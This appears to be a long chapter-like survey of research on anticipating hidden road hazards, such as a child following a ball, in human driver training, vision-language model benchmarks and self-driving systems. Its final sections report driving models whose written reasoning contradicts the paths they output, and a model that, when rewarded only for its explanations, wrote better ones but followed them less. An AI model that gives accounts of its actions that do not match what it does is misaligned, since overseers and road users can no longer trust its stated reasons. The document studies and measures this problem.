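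Transfer means applying what one has learned to a situation that was not in the training. It is called near transfer if the new situation closely resembles a training example, and far transfer if it doesn't. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the earlier RAPT studies and reported both kinds, with benefits immediately after training and a week later. In one simulator study, trained drivers looked at the critical place 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for untrained drivers. On real roads, the figures were 64.4 and 37.3 per cent. The review gives no separate rates for similar and dissimilar scenes, so it is unclear how much of the benefit was lost in far transfer. It also mentions a driver training study in which the benefits faded with time.

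Such transfer from about ten examples is impressive compared with that of the networks in the grid experiments. But the trainees also received explanations, and they already knew about trucks, crossings and pedestrians. They may have learned a single rule, to look wherever something blocks the view. That rule would cover many scenes unlike the training ones, but it would not help with a ball on an open road, where nothing blocks the view.

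### Effects on crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sponsored a much larger trial to test whether the training prevents crashes. Thomas and colleagues recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at six California licensing offices, just after they passed their road test. Each office gave everyone RAPT one week and only its initial test the next.

That initial test showed that licensed drivers can miss most hazards. Drivers in the training group clicked on an average of 1.98 of the nine main hazards. After the training they averaged 6.77, but they saw the same nine scenes, so they may have remembered the answers. The comparison group did not take a second test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice.

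Over the following year, Thomas and colleagues found no overall difference in crashes between the two groups. Trained young men had a crash rate 23.7 per cent lower than untrained young men, a statistically significant difference. Trained young women had a rate 10.7 per cent higher than untrained young women, but that difference could well be chance. The researchers had planned to compare the sexes, so they did not find the men's result by searching through many comparisons, but they could not explain why the training would help only men. Drivers with better RAPT scores, or with larger improvements, did not have fewer crashes, which makes it harder to attribute the men's lower crash rate to better anticipation.

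The trial doesn't show that anticipation is useless, because there were only about 5 to 13 crashes per 100 drivers in the year, depending on age, sex and training, and many of them may have had nothing to do with a hidden hazard. NHTSA's guidance on such training cites a study in which new drivers who failed a hazard perception test were more likely to crash the following year. It also cites a review of 19 studies of hazard perception training, all of which found that young drivers' skills improved, though none measured crashes.

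### How much people already know when they start to drive

These studies measured experience by how long someone had been driving. They did not record what drivers had seen or been told before then, which makes up most of a new driver's experience. By 16, she has spent years as a pedestrian and a passenger. She has probably chased a ball herself, and an adult has probably told her not to follow one into the road.

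Drivers keep learning from examples after they get a licence. According to *Self-explaining roads*, a review of research on visual perception and road design, novices are worse at predicting where hazards will be because they have had less time to learn the statistical regularities of roads. Experienced drivers also adapt their scanning to the type of road, while novices tend to scan every road the same way. Drivers could improve in this way through direct association, without chaining separate facts together.

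Driving experience is unlikely to explain why people expect a child to follow a ball, though. Suppose Crundall's experienced drivers had each driven 5,000 miles a year for 3.4 years, or 17,000 miles. At the rate in the invented logs, one ball every 100,000 miles, about one driver in six would have met a ball on the road, and fewer than one in a hundred would have seen a child follow it. If nearly all of them would still expect a child, most must have learned this some other way. They may have inferred it from what they knew about children or read it in a theory-test question.

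To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would need a precursor that was new to everyone. Participants could watch children in a simulated park chase an unfamiliar toy whenever it rolled away, then later drive past the same toy as it rolled into a street. If they looked for a child the first time, and more often than participants who had seen the toy roll away without anyone chasing it, they would have combined two things they had learned separately. This experiment would still not test Mitchell's argument that people rely on innate knowledge of objects and other agents, because every participant would also have at least 16 years of experience with both.

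## Tests of vision-language models on hazards not yet visible

In Crundall's test for drivers, the screen goes black just before the hazard appears, and the driver has to predict what happens next. Researchers can test vision-language models (VLMs) in much the same way. They would show the model a ball rolling onto the road, stop before any child is in view, and ask what may happen and what the driver should do.

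### What a fair test needs

The input has to end before the hazard becomes visible. If the last frame shows a child's leg behind a bumper, the model only has to recognise a child. Choosing where to end the input takes judgement. According to *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025), the moment when an accident becomes predictable is subjective, and even a correct prediction may be useless if it comes too late.

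A test has to score the inferred cause as well as the advice. "Slow down" suits almost any video that ends in a crash, so a model could give that advice every time and score well without inferring anything. If the model also has to name the hazard, for example that a child may follow the ball from the left, researchers can check the child, the ball and the side separately.

A fair test also needs scenes without a hidden hazard. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 contains a hidden hazard, and a model gives a warning in 90 per cent of those scenes and in 5 per cent of the others. In 100,000 scenes, it gives 90 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 of its warnings are correct. A test made up only of hazardous scenes would show the 90 per cent detection rate but none of these false warnings.

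A warning can be justified even if no child appears. In the invented logs, a child follows only 5 of every 100 balls, but slowing down for all of them is sensible. A warning should count as a false alarm only if the scene doesn't support it, for example if it predicts a child because of a ball inside a fenced tennis court.

### PotentialRiskQA and PR-Reasoner

In a 2024 paper, Charoenpitaks, Nguyen and colleagues explored hazard prediction with models that combine images and text, using a dataset called DHPR (cited in *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans*, 2026). In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues built a test around the time between an early sign of a hazard and the hazard itself. They released it in November 2025 and have since revised it.

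The PotentialRiskQA dataset contains 523 scenarios filmed from the driver's position. The videos come from YouTube, Bilibili, existing datasets and the researchers' own recordings with real cars. Each scenario is labelled with the times when the precursor appears, when the hazard becomes directly visible, and when the collision or near-collision happens. The median time from the precursor to the visible hazard is 1.63 seconds, in which a car doing 50 kilometres an hour covers about 23 metres. The median time from the precursor to the collision or near-collision is about 2.9 seconds.

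The scenarios fall into ten categories. The largest, blind zones, has 153 scenarios in which the road layout or another driver's reaction suggests that someone is out of sight. Others include cargo falling off vehicles, sudden changes in movement, and unusual objects (37 scenarios). There is no category for balls, but a ball rolling into the road would probably count as an unusual object, or as a blind zone if parked cars hid the child.

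A model receives five frames covering two seconds, all from before the hazard is visible. It must describe the scene, identify the precursor, infer the hazard, advise the driver, and give a command such as "slow down and keep lane". PR-Reasoner, Liu and colleagues' training method for this task, first trains a model on two other driving datasets, then on complete answers from PotentialRiskQA and on separate questions about each of the five steps.

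Liu and colleagues tested seven open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, before and after this training. They kept 15 per cent of the scenarios, about 78, for the test. Another model, Qwen-VL-max, graded the answers against the experts' account of each scene, from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (fully correct). Liu and colleagues then rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the seven models.

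| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Inferring the right hazard from the precursor** | 0.22–0.36 | 0.27–0.45 |
| **Avoiding unsupported claims of risk** | 0.02–0.13 | 0.03–0.26 |
| **Recommending a good action** | 0.27–0.60 | 0.77–0.83 |

On this scale, 0.33 means "weakly correct" and 0.67 means "mostly correct". The trained models gave good advice, but their inferences about the hazard were on average only around "weakly correct". Even the best model did badly at avoiding unsupported claims, scoring 0.26 on a measure where higher is also better.

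The gap between recommending an action and inferring the hazard is clearest in the smallest model. Training raised its action score from 0.33 to 0.79, but its hazard inference score only from 0.26 to 0.27. Every scenario ends in a collision or near-collision, so a habit of recommending caution could produce much of the gain in the action score. That score also rewards commands that a driving system can carry out, and a model can learn to put its recommendations in that format.

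### What the training improved

Liu and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would be enough by asking two of the untrained models either to predict the risk directly or to identify a precursor first. Asking for a precursor raised the scores for inferring the hazard only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.29 for a 4-billion-weight InternVL model and from 0.34 to 0.36 for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. It also lowered the Qwen model's score for avoiding unsupported claims from 0.18 to 0.04. A model asked to find something unusual may report it even in ordinary scenes.

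The separate questions about each step were more useful. Adding them to the training raised the score for avoiding unsupported claims from 0.07 to 0.16 for one model and from 0.10 to 0.26 for the other. These questions give the model direct practice in inferring the hidden hazard from the precursor, a step that recordings of human driving leave unlabelled, but they raised the Qwen model's score for inferring the hazard only from 0.38 to 0.39.

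Liu and colleagues inspected low-scoring answers from the trained Qwen model, though they don't report how many. In 80.6 per cent of the answers they inspected, the model had mixed up which road user was where, or which one was doing what. A model that makes this kind of mistake might connect the ball with a child but predict the child on the wrong side of the street. The Qwen model also often missed the precursor, or connected the wrong cue to a familiar kind of danger.

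The test set was too small to compare the ten categories, so Liu and colleagues compared them using all 523 scenarios, including those in the training data. The results therefore show how much the model had learned, but not how well it generalises. Weighted by category size, the Qwen model's average score for inferring the hazard was about 0.43, compared with 0.39 before training. It still often got the hazard wrong, even though it had trained on the correct answers to three quarters of these scenarios.

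The model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.45 for general blind zones and from 0.28 to 0.44 for unusual objects. It fell from 0.41 to 0.29 for blind zones at crossings and intersections, where Liu and colleagues found that the model often misjudged how its own car was approaching. Novice drivers in Pradhan and colleagues' simulator usually got a similar scene wrong, in which a truck hid part of a crossing.

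Training produced features useful for driving. When Liu and colleagues fed the Qwen model's internal activity into a small network that plans a path, the network scored 71.1 on NAVSIM, a general driving benchmark, compared with 67.1 before the model's training. Changing only the prompt made almost no difference. The planner's safety scores and its progress along the route both improved, so it had not simply become more cautious. However, NAVSIM's overall score doesn't measure responses to hidden hazards.

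### Model judges and missing human scores

With only about 78 test scenes, small gains are uncertain. The Qwen model's score for inferring the hazard rose from 0.36 to 0.39, but the 95 per cent interval around each figure is about ±0.09 or 0.10. All seven models improved on this measure, which is stronger evidence that training helped, although they all answered the same questions.

The grading also depends on what happened next in each video. Suppose a ball rolls out beside a row of parked cars, and one of the cars then pulls out. A model that expected a child would get a low grade for inferring the hazard, even though its answer was reasonable. People would lose marks in the same way, so scores from human drivers on the same clips would show how large this effect is. It could be large, because Crundall's drivers did much worse when the clip ended as soon as the precursor appeared.

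Models also wrote most of the reference answers. Two experts summarised each risk, then one model drafted the answers, a second checked them and a third merged the corrections. Experts reviewed 10 per cent of the answers and found that 3.8 per cent of those needed redoing. A model trained on such answers may get better grades partly because it has learned to imitate their style.

The judge is also from the same family as three of the tested models. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this can distort results. They asked ten student drivers in Lima, ten in New York and ten VLMs the same 20 questions about each of 20 dashcam clips. A Qwen model then rated how well pairs of text answers agreed, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average agreement between people and models was 0.218, but it fell to −0.004 when they left out two models related to the judge. A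 similar bias could raise the Qwen models' scores in PotentialRiskQA relative to those of the InternVL models, but it wouldn't explain why the InternVL models improved with training.

One question in Robusto-2, close to the ball problem, is what would have had to happen in the clip for the driver to crash. To answer, a viewer has to think of something that isn't in the video, such as a child running out. Across the questions as a whole, the drivers from Lima and New York gave similar answers, while the models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled the drivers'.

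Cespedes and colleagues measured only whether answers agreed, not whether they were right, so the results can't show who anticipates hazards better. From a pool of 200 clips, they also chose the 20 that models disagreed about most. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview are probably much stronger than the small open models in the study, but they received one frame per second and the open models received ten. Differences between the two groups could therefore come from the input as well as from ability.

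### Whether the answer comes in time

Liu and colleagues measured how long two of their trained models took to answer on an Nvidia H20, a data-centre processor. The following times are in seconds.

| | InternVL, 4 billion weights | Qwen, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Command only, no reasoning** | 1.15 | 2.02 |
| **Full answer from 2 seconds of video** | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| **Full answer from 1 second of video** | 0.99 | 1.64 |

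The median time between the precursor and the visible hazard is 1.63 seconds. If the models started as soon as the precursor appeared, the InternVL model would typically finish its full answer about 0.14 seconds before the hazard came into view, and the Qwen model about 0.7 seconds after. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 21 metres while waiting for InternVL's full answer, or 33 metres for Qwen's, and would still have to brake after that.

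Writing out the reasoning accounts for only about a third of a second of the delay, and most of the delay remains when the model gives just a command. Using one second of video instead of two saves more time and improved the scores for inferring the hazard, to 0.39 for the InternVL model and 0.44 for the Qwen model. But both models then made more unsupported claims, and the Qwen model's score for avoiding them fell from 0.26 to 0.11.

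A car could run a VLM alongside a faster system that handles ordinary driving. Because the VLM answers slowly, it would then be most useful for precursors that last, such as a school bus at the kerb or children playing on the pavement. A ball that has just rolled into the road leaves much less time to react.

### Inferring road users behind other vehicles

PotentialRiskQA relies on videos of crashes and near misses, which are rare. *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset that gives the positions of road users even when other objects mostly hide them from the cameras. The difficulty was identifying which hidden road users mattered to the car.

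They used a network that predicts where the car will go, given the positions of other road users. First they gave it everyone's position, then only the positions of those who were visible, and measured how much its prediction changed. This difference is the planning KL-divergence, or PKL. Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of visible road users, and $\mathrm{PKL}(\mathcal V)$ is the difference between the path predicted from that set and the path predicted from everyone. The importance of a hidden road user $h$ is

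$$\text{Gain}(h)=\text{PKL}(\mathcal V)-\text{PKL}(\mathcal V\cup\{h\}).$$

A pedestrian behind a van who is about to cross has a high gain, because knowing about her should change the predicted path a great deal. A pedestrian behind a wall far from the road has a gain near zero. Unlike time to collision, the measure can identify a danger when nothing visible is on a collision course. It would not identify a ball that no child is following, because no hidden road user would be there to reveal.

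Chahe and colleagues selected 1,250 two-second scenes in which hidden road users mattered most, 1,000 for training and 250 for testing. The models had to identify what kind of road user was hidden, what was hiding it, where it was, and how urgent the risk was, among other things. The best of 18 models not trained on these scenes, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion weights, averaged 44.0 per cent correct across the multiple-choice fields. After training, an InternVL model with 14 billion weights reached 59.4 per cent, and a Qwen model with only 3 billion reached 47.8 per cent.

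A 7-billion-weight Qwen model got 54.3 per cent right after training on the selected scenes, but only 40.5 per cent after training on randomly chosen hidden road users. This is encouraging because developers can't label every parked van, but they could use such a measure to find the ones that matter.

The test is easier than the ball problem in one respect. A road user counted as hidden if less than 40 per cent of it was visible, so a model could sometimes see part of a car or a person's head and had to recognise the road user from that. In the ball problem, no part of the child is visible.

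The reference answers are also uncertain. Chahe and colleagues told GPT-5 what the hidden road user was and where it was, then had it describe the visual evidence. Its descriptions may therefore cite clues that would not have been enough to work out the answer. The researchers checked some of the descriptions by hand.

Two of the trained models got the urgency right in 54.8 per cent of cases, with an F1 score of 0.388 (a measure that also takes false positives into account). If the F1 score weights each level of urgency by how often it occurs, a model would get the same figures without inferring anything from the image, by giving every scene the most common level.

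Chahe and colleagues report response times of 47 to 323 milliseconds per scene for their trained models, far shorter than those in PotentialRiskQA. That is surprisingly fast for models that write out a structured description. The figures may be averages over several scenes processed at once, in which case a single scene would take longer. The researchers suggest running such a model two to five times a second alongside the car's main vision system.

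### Hazard warnings for nearly every scene

In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three VLMs on 500 still images of roads in Bangladesh, where rickshaws, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians often share the same space. Annotators had marked a major hazard in 445 of the images. The models correctly judged whether there was a hazard in 88.0 to 89.2 per cent of images, about the same as the 89.0 per cent they would have scored by always answering "yes".

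The models did worse on more detailed questions. The last column of the table shows the score for always answering that the main hazard is a rickshaw and that the risk is latent, meaning not yet immediate.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | InternVL3, 8 billion weights | MiniCPM-V-4.6 | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main hazard** | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| **Timing of the risk** | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% |

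The Qwen model chose the rickshaw category as the main hazard in 426 of the 500 images. On timing, MiniCPM called 217 risks immediate and the other 283 both immediate and latent, but never called a risk latent alone. A car that acted on such answers would tend to brake too soon or too hard. InternVL was best at judging severity, with 61.2 per cent correct, but it recognised none of the 58 high-severity scenes.

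The models' advice overlapped with the annotators' in 67 to 73 per cent of scenes but matched it completely in fewer than 2 per cent. The models often recommended slowing down or preparing to brake. They had more trouble with specific advice, such as watching the place where something blocks the view, which a driver needs to do when a ball rolls out from between parked cars.

The timing scores may make the models look weaker than they are. A still image doesn't show how fast the car or anyone else is moving, so it is partly a matter of opinion whether a rickshaw just ahead is an immediate risk. Four undergraduates each labelled a quarter of the images, and two of them then reviewed all the labels, including their own. Al Maruf and colleagues did not measure how often people labelling independently would agree. Many of the hazards were also already visible, so the labels test whether a model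 can judge how a danger will develop more than whether it can infer that someone it can't see is there.

Because memory was limited, the researchers compressed the Qwen and InternVL models by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which can lower accuracy. But compression is unlikely to explain the poor timing scores, because MiniCPM ran without it and scored lowest.

### Plausible answers without an image

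A model may give a sensible answer about a street without using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 models about driving scenes, then replaced the images with black ones and repeated the questions. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models on multiple-choice questions about how objects in the scene were moving. With three options per question, guessing would give about 33 per cent.

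| | Original image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| **LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights** | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights** | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| **Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights** | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| **Phi-3** | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first three models did about as well without the image. The questions stated which camera had recorded the object and where it was in the picture, and a model can guess from this how the object is likely to be moving. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, 78.6 per cent of the answers about the car's own future movement were "going straight", so they rebalanced the questions. The larger Qwen model and Phi-3 did much worse with black images, so not all the models relied on guesses from the text.

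Advice was even easier to give without an image. GPT-3.5 graded GPT-4o's recommendations at 75.8 out of 100 when it had the images and 73.2 when it had only the text. General advice, such as keeping a safe distance, suits most scenes. When the question mentioned that something was wrong with the image, many of the models became less accurate, and some replied that they couldn't tell.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. A black-image control is still useful for newer models, because a more capable model can also guess better from the text. In PotentialRiskQA, where every scenario is dangerous, this control would show how much of the action score a model can get without seeing the road.

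### How to run the test with a ball

Tests with a ball need such a control more than tests of most other hazards, because driving handbooks state the rule outright. If the question mentions a ball, a model can answer from the text alone. Researchers should therefore ask only how likely someone is to enter the road in the next few seconds, from where, and why.

Clips could come from existing accident videos. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 11,727 of them and added descriptions of the causes in *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*. Liu and colleagues used some of these videos for PotentialRiskQA. The object labels cover traffic lights and road users such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but not balls, so a researcher would have to search the descriptions or look through the videos to find a ball followed by a child. A collection of accidents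 also leaves out the balls that no child followed, so it can't show whether a model gives the right probability that a child will follow.

A better method would be to film the same residential street several times, changing only what comes into the road. Editing a ball into existing footage would be cheaper, but it could leave unnatural edges like those around Rosenfeld and colleagues' pasted elephant. Two imaginary models, each tested on 100 clips of each kind, might produce these results.

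| | Model A warns of a child | Model B warns of a child |
|---|---|---|
| **A ball rolls out** | 90 | 90 |
| **A plastic bag blows out** | 86 | 20 |
| **Nothing comes out** | 84 | 12 |
| **Black screen** | 80 | 0 |

The two models look equally good in the first row alone. The other rows show that model A warns of a child almost regardless of the input. The ball adds only 6 warnings to the 84 that model A gives for an empty street, while it adds 78 for model B. Some warnings about the empty street are reasonable, since children live there, but they should come with a much lower probability.

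The researcher could then film the ball rolling out from the other side. Model B should now predict that the child will come from that side too. If it doesn't, it has probably made the kind of binding error that was common in the failures Liu and colleagues inspected, and a car relying on it might steer away from the ball and towards the child.

Even if model B passes, it may only have recognised the ball and repeated what its training text contained about balls. To check whether it can make the inference itself, the researcher could repeat the unfamiliar-toy experiment with two copies of the model, only one of which has been shown videos of children chasing the toy in a park.

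## What driving systems do with such cues

A model's correct answer that a child may follow a ball only makes a car safer if it changes how the car drives. A driving system has to turn sensor data into a path and a speed several times a second. Its developers also have to make that output sensible in situations that rarely appear in their recordings.

### What pure imitation got wrong

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, tried imitation learning on a large scale in 2018. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving. A separate perception system gave the network a view of the scene from above instead of camera images. This view included lanes, traffic lights, stop signs and speed limits, and showed vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes. The network used it to predict the car's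 path over the next two seconds.

That view did not include balls. Even if every driver in the recordings had slowed down for one, the network could not have learned to do so, because its input would have been the same as for an empty street.

Pure imitation also failed in much more ordinary situations. Bansal and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which the network's output moves a simulated car and so changes the network's next input. Small errors then add up, and the car drifts into positions that never occur in the recordings of human drivers. In 20 scenarios with a car parked at the roadside, the imitating network hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In 20 others, the car started off-centre on a curve, and the network never recovered.

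The network could also rely on the car's recent movements, which were part of its input, as a shortcut. Human drivers brake before a stop sign, so a network can predict most of the braking by continuing what the driver has already started. When such a network drives by itself, no driver starts the braking, so it never stops. The same could happen with the ball, since a network could closely match the recorded drivers as they slowed down without having learned to start slowing down itself. The remedy was to hide the car's past movements in half of the training examples.

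To teach recovery, the researchers altered recorded drives. They moved the middle of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, which the original drivers had not done, so the researchers added penalties for those outcomes. The penalty for collisions at future step $k$ was

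$$\mathcal L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y),$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the view in pixels, $B_k$ is the predicted probability that the car covers a given pixel, and $O_k$ is 1 if another road user was there at that moment and 0 otherwise. In half of the examples, chosen at random, training ignored the human driver and used only penalties of this kind. The resulting network hit the parked car in 10 per cent of the scenarios and recovered on every curve.

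The penalty is based on where other road users later went. If a child ran out within two seconds, a predicted path that hit her would count as an error, even if she was still hidden at the time of the prediction. In principle, a network could learn about latent hazards from such outcomes. But the altered drives changed only the car's own path, so they added no new children, and the network still had no ball from which to predict a child.

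Two tests in *ChauffeurNet* remain useful. The first compared how well networks drove with how well they did in an open-loop test, where a network predicts what the recorded driver did next but never controls the car. The purely imitating network made smaller errors in the open-loop test than the improved one, although it drove far worse. The second test removed the stop sign from 20 simulated scenes and changed nothing else. The car stopped when the sign was there and drove on when it wasn't, so it was responding to the sign. A developer could run the same test with a ball if the network receives balls as input.

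*Learning to Drive*, Waymo's blog post about the work, argued more broadly that many expert examples are not enough, because a system also needs to know why the expert acted and what she was reacting to. The post expressed doubt that a network could learn this from correlations alone, without testing alternatives in simulation.

### Searching millions of miles for rare events

One way to get more rare cases is to search driving logs for them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo selected 4,021 clips of 20 seconds for a public dataset of unusual driving situations. Waymo applied rules to the automatic labels in its logs to find candidates, such as cyclists losing control or pedestrians crossing where something hid them. For some unusual objects, it used Google's Gemini model to search the database.

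In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers accepted about 30 per cent of that material, leaving roughly 0.03 per cent of the total. Xu and colleagues describe the dataset as covering events with a frequency below 0.03 per cent, but that figure is the share of all driving left after the search and review, for all kinds of event combined, rather than a threshold that each event had to meet.

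A particular event can be much rarer. In the invented logs, a ball appears once every 100,000 miles. If each appearance takes up a tenth of a mile, balls account for a millionth of the distance, about 300 times less than Waymo's whole selection. Even if the search found every ball, the 2,037 training clips would contain about six, and probably none with a child following.

The search might not find them all either. Its criteria for debris mention objects that could damage the car, such as large boxes, glass and metal. A ball would not qualify on those grounds, so someone would have to prompt Gemini to look for balls specifically.

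The dataset measures driving quality with the Rater Feedback Score. At a critical moment in each clip, experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model's path gets the rating of a path it stays close to. If it strays outside a tolerance, the score falls quickly, but never below 4. Published entries scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The best, Poutine, writes out its reasoning before it predicts a path. But its developers also trained it to maximise this score, so its lead doesn't show that reasoning helped.

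The tolerance is so wide that the score can miss whether a model anticipates the child. At 40 kilometres an hour, a path may be up to 4 metres ahead of or behind the rated one after three seconds, and 7.2 metres after five. Suppose the experts prefer a path that slows gently for a ball, at half a metre per second squared. After five seconds the car is down to 31 kilometres an hour and is 6.25 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. A model that ignored the ball and kept its speed would therefore still get full marks. The score can penalise a model for failing to brake hard for a visible child, but not for failing to ease off the accelerator before the child appears.

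The raters also had instructions to choose a moment when the car had already begun to react. Models receive the car's recent speed and acceleration, so some may simply continue the reaction, as the network in *ChauffeurNet* did at stop signs.

In the one comparison that Xu and colleagues report, training on the unusual clips slightly raised the score of a model based on Gemini, from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal test set. Giving the model more cameras added another 0.08, and letting it sample several paths added 0.09.

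### Generating rare scenes

A developer who can't find enough recordings of balls on the road could generate more with a world model, a network that learns to produce what a camera would record next, given the scene so far and the car's movements. The generated scenes can contain new objects and people, unlike those made by altering paths in *ChauffeurNet*.

Such scenes can teach the driving network that a child may follow a ball if the world model learned this from footage of children running after balls. Otherwise, the balls in its scenes will roll across the road by themselves, and a developer who wants a child to follow has to add one, as in a hand-built simulator.

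Other simulators start from real drives. AlpaSim, which the chip company NVIDIA used to test the driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), builds a three-dimensional model of a street from a recording. If the tested car leaves the recorded path, AlpaSim produces the images its cameras would have captured from the new position. Other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, so a child runs out only if one did in the original drive, and at the same moment however fast the car approaches. This is useful for testing whether a car slows down in time, but it doesn't provide more recorded cases of children running out.

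### Training on reasons as well as actions

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces both text and a path for the car. Recordings of human driving leave out the driver's reasons, so the developers supplemented a basic training set of 80,000 hours of driving with 700,000 clips, each with a short explanation of what the driver did and why.

The annotators who wrote these explanations, either people or models such as GPT-5, had to choose the driver's decision from a fixed list that included yielding to somebody and changing lanes. They could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, and not, for example, a child who appeared later. They also could not include vague advice to be cautious or hypothetical factors with no direct link to what the car did.

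These rules suit a stopped lorry better than a ball. If a driver slows for a ball and no child comes, the explanation could name the ball as the cause, because it is visible. But the fixed list has no entry for slowing in case somebody is hidden. The closest entries are yielding to a specific road user and adjusting speed to features of the road, such as a bend. An annotator might also leave out the possible child as hypothetical, although the child is why the ball matters. A network would then learn no more from the label than from the driver's speed.

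To test whether the explanations improved driving, the developers trained versions of a model with half a billion weights on the same clips. Each version proposed six paths. The table shows the average distance over six seconds between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

| Training target | Ordinary clips | Difficult clips |
|---|---|---|
| **Path only** | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| **Path and name of the action** | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
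| **Path and full explanation** | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

On difficult clips, explanations reduced the error by about 12 per cent, but roughly half of that came from naming the action without giving a reason. The error was also measured on the best of six paths, which is generous because a car can drive only one. In a separate evaluation of the path the model rated most likely, the average error was around two metres.

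The closed-loop results come from 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each in AlpaSim.

| | Path only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Left the road** | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| **Came too close to another road user** | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| **Distance between such events** | 0.38 km | 0.50 km |
| **The same, without close encounters that were not the car's fault** | 0.86 km | 0.87 km |

*Alpamayo-R1* presents the second row as a 25 per cent reduction, but the difference is one percentage point, which is less than one of the 75 scenes and smaller than the stated uncertainty. The drop in how often the vehicle leaves the road is more convincing, but it has little to do with hidden pedestrians.

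The developers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. They added three rewards one after another. For two of these, another model graded the explanations from 0 to 5, and a set of rules checked whether the path matched the explanation.

| Rewards | Grade for the explanation | Share of paths that matched it | Close encounters |
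|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| **Good explanation** | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| **Good explanation, matching path** | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| **Good explanation, matching path, safety** | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When training rewarded the model only for good explanations, it wrote much better ones but followed them less often. Rewarding a match between its explanations and its actions fixed this but did not reduce close encounters. Close encounters fell most with the safety reward, which penalised dangerous paths directly. So a car could learn to write that a child may follow the ball without becoming more likely to slow down, unless its training also rewards slowing down.

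### Models that do not do what they say

*Alpamayo-R1* measured this match on its own data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) measured it for ten models on a new dataset, KITScenes LongTail. The dataset contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany, with roadworks, accidents, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at high speed.

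In one example, a model generates text stating that the right side of its lane is closed ahead, so it will slow down and steer slightly left, but it then outputs a path that goes straight on at the same speed.

To count such cases, Wagner and colleagues divided the five-second path into its first three seconds and its last two. For each part, a small language model gave the written reasoning one steering label and one acceleration label, and fixed rules did the same for the path. This gives four pairs of labels to compare per scene. The researchers call the share of pairs that match "semantic reasoning-action coherence", and a scene is fully coherent if all four match.

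They also rated each path from 0 (a crash) to 10 (driving like the expert). A safe path that ignores the navigation instruction gets about 4. Finally, they fed the actions from the written reasoning into a simple mathematical model of a car and rated the resulting path. Here are five of the ten models.

| Model | Fully coherent scenes | Rating of the model's path | Rating of its stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
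| **Cosmos-Reason2** (for robots and vehicles) | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** (general) | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| **AutoVLA** (driving) | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| **Alpamayo 2** (driving) | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| **Molmo2-ER** (for robots) | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Full coherence is a strict standard because all four comparisons must agree. If each agreed 77 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would agree in only 35 per cent of scenes. Average agreement on single comparisons ranged from 50 to 77 per cent, which is still low for a system whose written reasons are supposed to explain its driving.

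For eight of the ten models, the stated actions earned a higher rating than the path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason well but fail to turn that reasoning into a path. The comparison somewhat favours the stated actions, because the researchers tuned their mathematical car on expert drives from the same dataset, while the models were not trained on that dataset. The weakest planners also gained the most, and a smooth, physically possible path may be an improvement for them regardless of their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna gained only 0.05, which is within the variation between runs.

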